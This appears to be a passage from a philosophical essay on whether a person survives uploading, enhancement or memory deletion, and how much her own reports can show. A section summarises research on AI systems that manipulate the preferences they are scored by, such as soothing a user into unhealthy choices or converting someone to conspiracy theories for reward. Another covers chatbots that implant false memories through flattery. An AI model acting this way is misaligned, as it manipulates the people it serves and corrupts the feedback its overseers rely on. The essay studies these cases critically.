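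Johnston gives a reason for not letting the later person decide. If the upload's beliefs about its past could settle whether Ana survived the scan, the number of people in the scanner would depend on attitudes that did not exist yet. He thinks the number of people at any moment should be settled by facts up to then, and he rejects Lewis's account of branching for the same reason.

The AI also has to decide what to ask. "Are you Ana?", "Do you dread the upload's pain as your own?" and "Are you glad you did this?" can have different answers. The last question is about *endorsement*, a person's approval of a change, given before or after it. Ana might approve of a scan that she expects to kill her if it would make her children rich. She might also regret an enhancement that she survived. She could regret it as her own decision only if she had survived, because otherwise someone else made the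 decision.

A person's answer also depends on how the change is worded. Ana might agree to become "more focused and harder to upset" but refuse to become "someone who no longer notices when her sister is unhappy", even if both describe the same change.

### Approval before, after, or both

Endorsement is still attractive as a working standard because Ana can give it without settling any metaphysical questions. The AI could require her to approve a description of the outcome beforehand, the outcome itself afterward, or both.

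Approval beforehand respects the person who made the request and has the most to lose. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains its main weakness in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She imagines that you could become a vampire. All your friends have done it, say it's wonderful, and wouldn't go back. But they also say you can't understand what it's like until you try it, and they are judging it with a vampire's tastes. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences. She argues that becoming a parent can be both.

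A year of enhancement could also be both. The AI could tell Ana what her test scores would probably be and how often she would see her sister, but not what it would be like to have that mind. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. That would be a strange reason for Ana to go ahead, because she has made it a condition that she still be herself. Approval beforehand still has some value despite Paul's problem, because Ana can understand "you will probably lose interest in your children" and refuse on that basis.

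A trial period would help if Ana could return from it. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019), a paper on deep brain stimulation, distinguishes effects that are only temporary from effects that someone can control. A cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. Many effects of stimulation stop when doctors turn off the current, so the patient gets repeated chances to decide whether to continue. The scan can't be reversed, but an enhancement with an off switch would let Ana try the new mind and then judge it with her old one, provided she could still remember and understand what it had been like.

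Approval given after the change avoids Paul's problem, since the later Ana knows what the new life is like. But the change may have produced the approval. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele describes Ann, an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and Beth, who is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works all day and, on reflection, wholeheartedly approves of her values. Mele concludes that autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values, so Beth can lack autonomy even though she now resembles Ann, who has it.

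Richter (2026) argues in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that a brainwashed person still has some autonomy, because she acts on her own intentions and can plan. That seems right, but it makes her approval harder to discount, since she can clearly explain to the AI why she is content.

Side effects of brain stimulation show which changes we would miss if we relied on a person's later approval. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* describes a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation gave him sexual urges that he could not control. Between episodes he did not want these urges, and he could object to them because his values had not changed. The paper contrasts his case with apathy, another possible effect of the surgery, which may change what patients value. Someone who has stopped caring about her old interests may not mind having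 lost them. Ana would probably complain if enhancement made her irritable, but she might not if it made her indifferent to her children.

Approval can also be unreliable when nobody has manipulated anyone. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, describes how people come to want less of what they cannot have without noticing that this is why. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. An upload that can never have a body again might sincerely conclude that bodies are overrated. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning, which does not usually reverse just because the options change. The AI could therefore offer the enhanced Ana a way back and see whether her preference changes, but it has no way back to offer the upload.

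A person's preferences can also adapt before the request. Perhaps Ana wants the AI to delete her memory of the assault because the police closed her case and she has stopped hoping for a trial. Her approval beforehand would then be as adaptive as the upload's approval afterwards, and an AI that checked only for changes after the procedure would miss this.

Requiring approval at both times gives the right answer about Beth, because she never agreed to the brainwashing. It is the most cautious of the three rules, but it would rule out some good changes. A man whose family drags him into addiction treatment may refuse beforehand and be grateful for the rest of his life. The rule is also easy to satisfy if the person asks for a change that includes approving of it afterward. If Ana agrees to an enhancement that includes being happy with the result, she will approve both times, and the AI will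 learn nothing new from her second approval.

Deleting a memory also makes it hard to ask for the person's approval afterward. Ana wants to lose the knowledge that the assault happened. To ask her later whether she approves, the AI would have to tell her what it removed, which would restore that knowledge. It could ask whether she is glad that it removed "something painful", but then she would be approving a description that leaves out almost everything. The written account suggested earlier would let the AI ask her, but it would not fully grant her request.

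### Margo's directive

The best-known dispute between an earlier and a later self concerns dementia. In 1991 the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, an Alzheimer's patient who enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter sandwiches, and who seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still competent, signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now got life-threatening pneumonia, the directive would rule out treatment even if doctors could easily cure her.

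Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a whole life good. Margo can no longer form or revise views about her life as a whole, so he thinks her earlier views still govern it, and that letting her die would respect her autonomy even though she is enjoying herself.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in 1995 that doctors should give much more weight to the patient in front of them. People who sign such directives often know little about what dementia is like, and may imagine something much worse than Margo's life. Once they have dementia, they can no longer correct the mistake. Dresser also uses Parfit's work to question whether the directive has authority if the present Margo has very little psychological connection to the woman who signed it. If they are different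 people, the directive is someone else's instruction to let Margo die.

Dresser's objection about information is stronger than the one about identity, because it applies even if Margo is the same person she was before dementia. As in Paul's problem, Margo had to decide about an experience she hadn't had, and her directive records a wrong guess about it. Dworkin can answer that people constantly make binding decisions about things they haven't experienced, and that somebody has to decide for Margo.

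Dworkin gives priority to the earlier Margo's wishes because she was competent and the later Margo isn't. But a successful enhancement should leave Ana at least as competent as before, so by Dworkin's reasoning the later Ana would be entitled to revise her earlier wishes, including her condition that she still be herself. If Ana wants that condition to bind her later self, she needs another argument, such as that the enhancement itself might change her mind.

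### Choosing the state in which to ask

Doctors in the Netherlands faced a real version of this problem. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had received deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, the stimulation put him into a manic state that a mood stabiliser did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him incompetent to make decisions. When they adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his movement became so much worse that he was confined to bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

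The doctors could leave the stimulation off and send him to a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or turn it on and send him to a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. They had to decide in which state to ask him which he preferred. They asked him with the stimulation off, when they judged him competent. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, so they had him legally committed there.

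The doctors' choice was sensible, but they could rely on competence only because the man was competent in just one of the two states. If he had been calm and capable of deciding in both, and had wanted different things in each, they would have needed another way to choose which wishes to follow. Ana's enhancement could put the AI in that position. The man's answer also doesn't show whether he expected to remain himself. He may have thought that being able to walk was worth the mania. As Richter notes, philosophers who study the patient's choice disagree about what it showed. Felicitas Kraemer takes it to be mainly about authenticity, or being one's true self, and Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy.

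Leentjens later returned to the case with two ethicists, Horstkötter and de Wert. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), they argue that brain stimulation can change a patient's narrative identity but does not turn him into a numerically different person. Most people revise their life stories at some point, for example after a divorce. Leentjens and the ethicists think the important question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating.

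Relying on the person's own word still leaves open when to ask for it. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* imagines a woman with anorexia who gives valid consent to stimulation. While the current is on, she embraces her new desires and asks for more. When it stops, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. She would call the change liberating during stimulation and disruptive afterward. The current being off isn't enough reason to favor her second answer, because the anorexia is also back by then. The AI should report both answers and the state in which she gave each.

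### How hard the result would be to explain

An AI could also estimate what the earlier Ana would think of the result if she understood it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain those wishes to people as they are now.

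In his example, someone picks box A hoping it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The distance is short because they would change their mind as soon as anyone told them where it was. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky introduced distance as a way to think about wishes, not as a test of survival, but an AI could borrow it to compare outcomes of the enhancement. If Ana ends up spending her weekends on number theory, the earlier Ana would understand after a short conversation. If she ends up devoted to a project that the earlier Ana could not follow even after years of study, the AI has much less reason to assume the earlier Ana would have agreed to it. The later Ana's contentment doesn't affect this estimate, so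 brainwashing her would not shorten the distance. As with connectedness, the AI should measure distance from the first request.

A change can be easy to explain and still be unacceptable. "You will be cruel to your sister and enjoy it" takes one sentence, and Ana would be appalled. The AI has to estimate whether she would approve as well as whether she would understand. It also has to explain the change without manipulating her, since a persuasive enough AI could make almost any outcome seem acceptable in an afternoon. And she learns very little about the scan from distance. An upload with exactly her memories and values would be easy to describe, but she could understand the description completely and still not know whether she was going to wake up.

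## Why a sincere report of survival proves little

Suppose Ana goes ahead with the scan. The upload starts up, recognises Ana's sister, asks after the children and says, "I'm still me." Even if the upload is sincere, it could be mistaken, so the AI still has to decide how much this report should raise its confidence that Ana survived.

### How much a report can change

Bayes' rule gives the answer. New evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here that means:

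odds of survival after the report = odds before × P(report if Ana was preserved) ÷ P(report if she was not)

Suppose the AI initially gives a 50 percent chance that the transformation preserved Ana. If it did, she would say "I'm still me" 99 percent of the time when asked. If it didn't, the result is a functional duplicate that is not Ana, either because it has no experiences or because it is a new person with her memories. The duplicate behaves exactly as she would, so it also says "I'm still me" 99 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, so the AI's estimate stays at 50 percent. Any other starting estimate would also stay the same. Asking again doesn't help, because each new answer also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

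A cruder failure is easier to catch. If a garbled scan produces an upload that says "I'm still me" only 30 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3.3, and hearing those words raises the AI's confidence that the person survived from 50 percent to about 77 percent.

The AI would not know which kind of failure to expect, so the next table splits the 50 percent chance of failure evenly between the two kinds.

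| | Before asking | After "I'm still me" | After any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana preserved | 50% | 61% | 3% |
| Faithful duplicate, not Ana | 25% | 30% | 1% |
| Crude failure | 25% | 9% | 96% |

The reassuring answer makes a crude failure much less likely, but it makes a faithful duplicate slightly more likely. Whatever the upload answers, it remains exactly twice as likely to be Ana as to be the duplicate. The AI would learn far more from a complaint than from reassurance, so the main reason to ask is to give the upload a chance to complain.

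This assumes that a faithful duplicate could fail to be Ana. On the Wide version of Parfit's criterion, a faithful upload with no rival is Ana. That leaves only crude failures of the upload to rule out, and the report is useful evidence against them. The ratio of 1 is a problem for people who think survival requires the same brain or the same stream of consciousness, and for anyone who doubts that the upload is conscious.

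### Reports that repeat what the person already believed

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. They asked the respondents whether whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, would be genuine revival. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes, five leaned towards no or were fairly sure it would not be, and one was unsure.

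One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic, "by definition of faithful emulation". Someone with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn they were now running on a computer, unless they had already made peace with the idea. So if researchers emulated all 22 respondents and repeated the survey, they should get roughly the same split of sixteen, five and one. That would be good evidence that the emulations were faithful, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

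The AI should therefore compare the upload's answer with what Ana believed before the scan. If she expected to survive and the upload is horrified, the scan may have damaged something. If she thought uploading was death and the upload is delighted, the scan may have changed her judgement, or the upload may find it hard to believe that Ana is dead when it remembers being her. A duplicate would find this equally hard to believe.

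Branching shows that sincere reports can be wrong even when everyone involved is conscious. After a non-destructive scan, BioDave and DigiDave both remember lying down in the scanner, and each says he is Dave. If at most one of them can be Dave, at least one sincere report is false. If the clinic starts a thousand uploads from the same file, there are 1,001 such reports and at least a thousand are false. DigiDave can't find out whether his own report is false by examining his memories, because every other upload started with the same ones. Destroying the original brain removes BioDave's report but gives DigiDave no better grounds for his own.

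### The Chip Test

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider proposed questioning the person during the change, a procedure she calls the Chip Test. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains the test and then criticises it.

Schneider worries that silicon chips could do everything a brain does without supporting consciousness. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal to life, so they might matter to consciousness too. The brain also does a lot of sophisticated work unconsciously, such as much of the work of driving a car. She therefore does not trust someone with an entirely silicon brain who says they are still conscious. But she does trust someone who has had one small part replaced, and she builds the test on this:

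1. Engineers suppress activity in one small region of the brain and let a chip take over its work. The region has to be smaller than anything the competing theories treat as the basis of consciousness, so that any loss will be gradual.
2. The person attends to her experience and checks whether any of it has faded or disappeared.
3. If it has, she says so and the engineers stop. One failure may only mean a bad connection, so they blame silicon itself only after many failures.
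4. If nothing has changed, they replace the next region.
5. If they replace the whole brain and she never notices a loss, Schneider concludes that the chips support consciousness.

Udell and Schwitzgebel call the original person r₀, the stages that follow r₁, r₂, and so on, and the person with an entirely silicon brain rₙ. The test exists because we have reason to doubt rₙ when it says it is conscious. They ask why we should trust the stages just before rₙ, whose brains are almost the same. The early stages are closer to an ordinary person, but consciousness wouldn't necessarily fade that early. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't guarantee accurate reports either, since people can slide into an error gradually.

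They illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model of the brain. In this model, an introspection module finds out what the person is experiencing by querying other regions. One of these, region B, normally hosts the feeling of thirst. Engineers replace region B with a chip that sends the same signals as the original tissue. When the module queries the chip, it gets the usual reply, and the person concludes that she still feels thirsty. She would conclude this whether or not the chip supports any feeling.

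Real introspection is surely messier, but Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the same thing could happen in a more realistic model. The chip is partly designed to send normal signals, so it can mislead her without anyone rigging it to. Better engineering therefore makes the test less likely to detect a loss. If the likelihood ratio is 1 at every stage, a hundred reassuring answers provide no more evidence than one.

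Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that the test has an "audience problem". Optimists about machine consciousness already believe that rₙ is conscious, so they don't need the test. Sceptics need it but shouldn't find it convincing, whatever they think introspection is. Some philosophers hold that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, and so cannot be wrong. A sceptic who agrees will say that an unconscious rₙ isn't introspecting, and must then wonder whether the late stages are either. A sceptic who thinks introspection can be wrong will say that rₙ and the late stages may both be introspecting but mistaken.

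The test still has some uses. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that it could reveal whether a replacement is organised like the original brain, which matters for consciousness according to some theories. A system that only passes signals forward might imitate Ana's behaviour well, but its parts might not work properly when connected one at a time to living tissue. An AI replacing Ana's brain should also question her at every stage in case she does notice a problem, but it shouldn't become more confident that her experience has survived each time she says she feels fine.

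### Whether anyone could be that wrong

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be badly wrong about her own fading experience. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon circuit would make him see blue where his own neurons make him see red. Surgeons install the circuit as a backup, with a switch. Each flip switches how the apple on his desk looks between red and blue, but the rest of his brain gets the same signals either way, so he notices nothing even when he is paying full attention. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that he could miss such a change, and concludes that the silicon circuit would produce the same experience as the neurons.

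Chalmers adds that there would be no point in running the experiment, because "we know what the result will be". He would report a constant shade of red. He says this report would make him even more convinced and would be hard to dispute, though it wouldn't be a proof. But if he would give the same report whether or not his experience changed, the report shouldn't convince him.

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) answers that the argument is meant for people who trust an ordinary person's reports but not a silicon duplicate's. They could extend their trust forward through the series from the person, or their mistrust backward from the duplicate, and nothing in the example favours either choice. It also wouldn't be strange for the people in between to be wrong. If you looked at a red tree through a device that turned its red light green, your eyes would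 receive exactly what they would from a green tree, and you would call the tree green even with excellent eyesight.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) says that gradual replacement may be just the kind of case where we should expect introspective reports to fail, since the person is guaranteed to give the same reports whether or not consciousness continues. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) also questions Chalmers's reasoning.

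Schwitzgebel is right that an upload's sincere report of survival proves little, but Chalmers may still be right that consciousness would survive the move to silicon. The AI can consider Chalmers's argument before anyone has been uploaded. If it finds the argument persuasive, it might start out 90 percent confident that consciousness survives instead of 50 percent, but the upload's report would leave that confidence at 90 percent. Schwitzgebel is also sympathetic to the idea that consciousness does not require human biology. He thinks the universe probably contains many intelligent species built very differently from us, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only we were conscious.

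Schwitzgebel doubts that exact functional duplicates of neurons are possible in silicon. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who emphasises how much a neuron's activity depends on biological details such as its many ion channels and the chemicals in the blood. If he is right, real uploads would differ from the people they came from, and some might notice. Their reports would then be more useful than the ratio of 1 implies. But the reports would mostly help engineers find faults in how the upload functions, and each repair would leave the upload with fewer faults to report.

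### How little it takes to produce the words

Something far less than a faithful copy of Ana could say "I'm still me". Suppose her father has died, and the family gives a language model ten years of his messages and tells it to answer as he would. It uses his nicknames for them and makes his jokes. If they ask whether it is really him, it may say yes or no depending on one line in its instructions. Nobody has scanned his brain, and Ana's mother learns nothing about whether he survived when she reads "It's me, love".

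Schwitzgebel argues against trusting such words by comparing them to mimicry in animals. Monarch butterflies are toxic, so predators avoid them, and viceroy butterflies have similar wings. Once you know that the viceroy is a mimic, you need evidence other than its wings to conclude that it is toxic too. Similarly, when a person talks fluently about their feelings, we can usually infer that they have some. But if engineers have designed a system to produce words that people will interpret as expressing feelings, its fluency isn't a good reason to think it has them. Schwitzgebel stresses that this does not show the system has no feelings.

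An upload's builders copy how a brain works instead of training a system to sound like someone, so an upload is not necessarily a mimic. But suppose Ana's upload slurs its words and forgets names when it first runs, and the engineers adjust it until its speech matches recordings of her. This makes it sound more like Ana regardless of what the scan captured. A badly failed upload that would have said "I'm still me" 30 percent of the time might now say it 99 percent of the time, and the report would no longer help detect even gross failures. Whoever examines the upload needs to know whether anyone trained its speech on Ana's records.

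The same problem would affect what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from sources such as videos, writings, medical data and other people's memories. Chalmers wonders whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein waking from a long coma or only a copy. If the AI adjusted its model until the model talked like Einstein, the model's statement "I am Einstein" would be little evidence that the AI had succeeded.

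Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed another test, meant to rule out imitation. They would keep an AI away from human discussions of consciousness and then see whether it could make sense of ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death. Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that this would satisfy sceptics either. The test also would not work for Ana's upload, which would remember years of films and conversations about such ideas. Engineers could delete those memories first, but that would damage the person they were trying to verify.

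### When the change affects the reporter

The faithful duplicate at least judges things as Ana would. Ana's other two requests could change the abilities she uses to make the report.

To say "I'm the same as before", Ana has to compare herself now with what she remembers being like, and decide whether the differences matter. If the AI changes her memory as well as her character, she may notice no important difference even though she has changed a lot. After the AI removes her memory of the assault, she may find no gap when she looks for one. Even if she remembers asking for a deletion, she can't tell how many memories the AI removed.

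Enhancement could change how she judges the differences. Chalmers's defence of introspection doesn't cover this case, because he limits it to rational people whose judgement is unimpaired. He says that when the mechanisms that form beliefs are impaired, as in people who are blind but believe they can see, "anything goes". Udell and Schwitzgebel raise the related possibility that if engineers replace the introspection module itself, the person may no longer be introspecting, though she would still answer questions about her experience.

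In some cases a glowing report should make the AI less confident that it has preserved the person. Suppose that only 60 percent of the people whom a year of enhancement preserves say they have lost nothing, because such a large change usually involves some loss and they can recognise it. Among people whose judgement it has distorted, 95 percent say they have lost nothing. With these invented figures, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.63, which lowers the AI's confidence from 50 percent to 39 percent. If Ana said that she loved her new abilities but missed being able to enjoy a silly film with her sister, that would be a better sign of preservation than complete satisfaction.

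One precaution is to change memory and judgement last, after asking the person about the other changes. That may work for a narrow treatment, but Ana has asked for better memory and reasoning, the abilities she would use to check the result.

### An AI that aims for the answer

The problem gets worse if the AI that changes Ana receives a higher score when she says she is satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can influence the preferences people use to judge them. AI training usually treats a person's preferences as fixed. In the paper's model, each action's score instead depends on the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state.

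In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified.

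In another example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob does not want this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. After that he likes them, and each further exposure scores +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob would give at each step, exposing him every time earns 100 points over three steps and 800 over ten. Its best strategy is therefore to convert him whenever the period is longer than two steps.

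An AI scored on Ana's weekly satisfaction would face a similar choice. It could improve her reasoning while protecting everything she cares about, which is difficult, or make her easier to please. She might object to the second kind of change for a week and then be happy with it for the rest of the year. The AI would not need to understand or intend any deception. A developer could produce the same result by trying many versions of the procedure and keeping those that drew the fewest complaints. These would include versions that preserved people well and versions that made people less inclined to complain.

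These examples show what such a scoring rule rewards, not how often real systems behave this way. But Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems already use such rules. For example, some recommender systems learn to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, including anything the system has led them to want.

An AI could instead score every outcome by the person's original preferences. That would protect Bob unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case the AI would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when it learned his preferences. In Ana's case, this scoring might lead an AI to discourage a new love of number theory just because she didn't have it when she made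 the request.

Shortening the period over which the AI adds up its score can also help. An AI that considered only the next step would leave Bob alone, because the first exposure lowers its score by 100 points. But Carroll and colleagues find that a short period can create other incentives to influence people. All eight objectives they compare have flaws. Some reward influence that people would not want, while others are so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. An AI with one of the cautious objectives might never harm Ana, but it might also refuse all three of her requests.

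Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. For Ana, a sensible first step would be to keep her answers out of the operator's score, so that the operator would gain nothing by making her easier to please. But even an independent examiner would still rely on the word of someone whose judgement may have changed.

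## Experiments on how well people notice changes in themselves

Whoever examines Ana will ask her whether she has changed, so it matters how well people can answer that question. Nobody has tested this on someone with an enhanced mind, but psychologists have shifted people's opinions and memories in small ways and then asked them what they used to think or had seen. Doctors have asked patients similar questions after disease or electrodes altered their brains. Most of these studies compare the person's answer with another source, such as a questionnaire from before the change or a spouse's account.

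### Remembering an old opinion

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students their opinions on bussing, the policy of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Students who agreed with one another later discussed it in small groups, where someone working for the experimenters argued strongly for the opposite view. The students tended to move towards that view. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first written down.

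Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found much the same with beliefs about facts. They asked American university students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited back people who had answered near either end of a nine-point scale. Six to eleven weeks later, 128 students in one experiment and 117 in another read a text of about 1,900 words arguing for or against spanking. The students then gave their current belief and tried to reproduce their earlier answer. In the table, 1 is the strongest possible belief on the student's original side and 5 is unsure.

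| Experiment and text | Belief before | Belief after reading | Earlier belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text for their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, text for their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text changed their belief by about 1.8 points on average, but their recollections of what they had believed before implied a change of less than half a point. Part of that gap has a cause other than persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. Even students who read a text they agreed with recalled their earlier belief as about 0.4 points milder than it was. After subtracting that drift, the recalled belief still shifted roughly two-thirds of the way toward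 the new one.

Students who understood or remembered the text better recalled their old beliefs no more accurately. This is weak evidence about enhancement, but it doesn't support the hope that a smarter Ana would be better at noticing that she had changed her mind. But Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as the topic partly because they expected students without children not to be strongly committed to a view on it. Ana would probably be less likely to misremember a belief she had acted on for years.

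The psychologist Michael Ross suggested that such errors arise because people work out their past opinions from their present ones and from an assumption about how likely those opinions are to have changed. Someone who assumes that her views are stable will therefore miss a change, while someone who expects a change may see one that never happened. In a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, students who took a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They believed the course had helped, though their grades were no better.

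Ana could make both mistakes at once. She is paying for better memory and reasoning, so she may exaggerate how bad they used to be. She doesn't expect to care less about her sister, so if that happens, she may assume she never cared much.

### Defending an answer they never gave

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 percent of the 354 swaps when they happened. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more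 when the two faces looked less alike.

Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices, and some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

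Few people care which of two strangers they found more attractive or which jam they preferred, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried the same thing with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They ran experiments with 140 and 232 people at a Swedish university. Participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how far they agreed with each of twelve policies, such as returning schools to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these across the midpoint of the line, so that someone who had supported a policy now appeared to oppose it. Participants could correct any answer they thought was wrong.

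Participants accepted about half of the reversed answers as their own, 52 percent in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second. When they rated the same policies again a few minutes later, their opinions had moved about 21 millimetres further towards the false answers they had accepted than towards those they had corrected. After a week the difference was about 13 or 14 millimetres. The table shows how often people ended up on the opposite side from their original answer.

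| What happened to the answer | Opposite side minutes later | Opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed and accepted | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Reversed and corrected | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
| Never reversed | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

(The first figure in each cell comes from the first experiment and the other from its repeat.)

Half the participants also had to explain their answers. Those who explained a reversed answer shifted about 10 millimetres further than those who only read it aloud. If an AI interviewing Ana tells her that she now prefers to be alone and asks her why, she may think of a reason and then come to prefer being alone because of it. An examiner should therefore ask what she prefers before telling her anything about herself.

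These experiments also give some support to self-report. When nobody had tampered with their opinions, people restated them to within about a millimetre on average. They were more likely to correct a reversal if they felt sure of the original answer. In the first experiment, average confidence was 70 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 56 for the ones they accepted. It would presumably be much harder to persuade Ana that she had said she didn't love her children. Strandberg and colleagues followed people for only a week, and the effect had already faded a good deal by then.

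### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

An AI could also change what Ana remembers without touching her brain. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had come on foot. Some answered on a survey form, and others typed their answers to a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot run by a language model, which praised their answers and added details to them.

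| Before the memory test | False memories at once | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading points, averaged across each group. People who had talked to the language model were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. Their false memories lasted the week, but the control group made more mistakes over that time, so the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with people and reinforce what they said, so the experiment shows the danger of a flattering interviewer, and a more careful one might do much less harm.

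Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Each group then saw either the same photographs again, copies in which an AI had altered half of them, or short AI-generated videos made from either version. The alterations included a changed facial expression and an added military vehicle. The researchers then asked about the originals. People who had seen the same photographs again had false memories on 18.9 percent of the questions about the altered half, compared with 31.4 percent for those who had seen altered photographs and 38.7 percent for those who had seen videos made from the altered photographs. This video group was also more confident in its false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5.

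All of this happened within minutes and involved pictures the researchers had chosen. Some participants may have remembered both versions and lost track of which came first. That is a milder mistake than remembering something that never happened, but it would still mislead an examiner who asked Ana about her past.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. These participants remembered more false details than people who had read a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* adds that being misled also made people less confident in what they remembered correctly, but notes that the study tested them immediately and on material with no personal importance to them.

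*The misinformation effect*, a recent re-examination by other researchers of the older false-memory work behind these studies, doesn't involve AI. It found that misleading information reliably distorts memory, but that part of the effect comes from people giving the answers they think the experimenter wants. If that also happened with the chatbots, some participants said they remembered a car only because they thought the police chatbot was looking for that answer. Ana might likewise tell the AI what she thinks she is expected to say.

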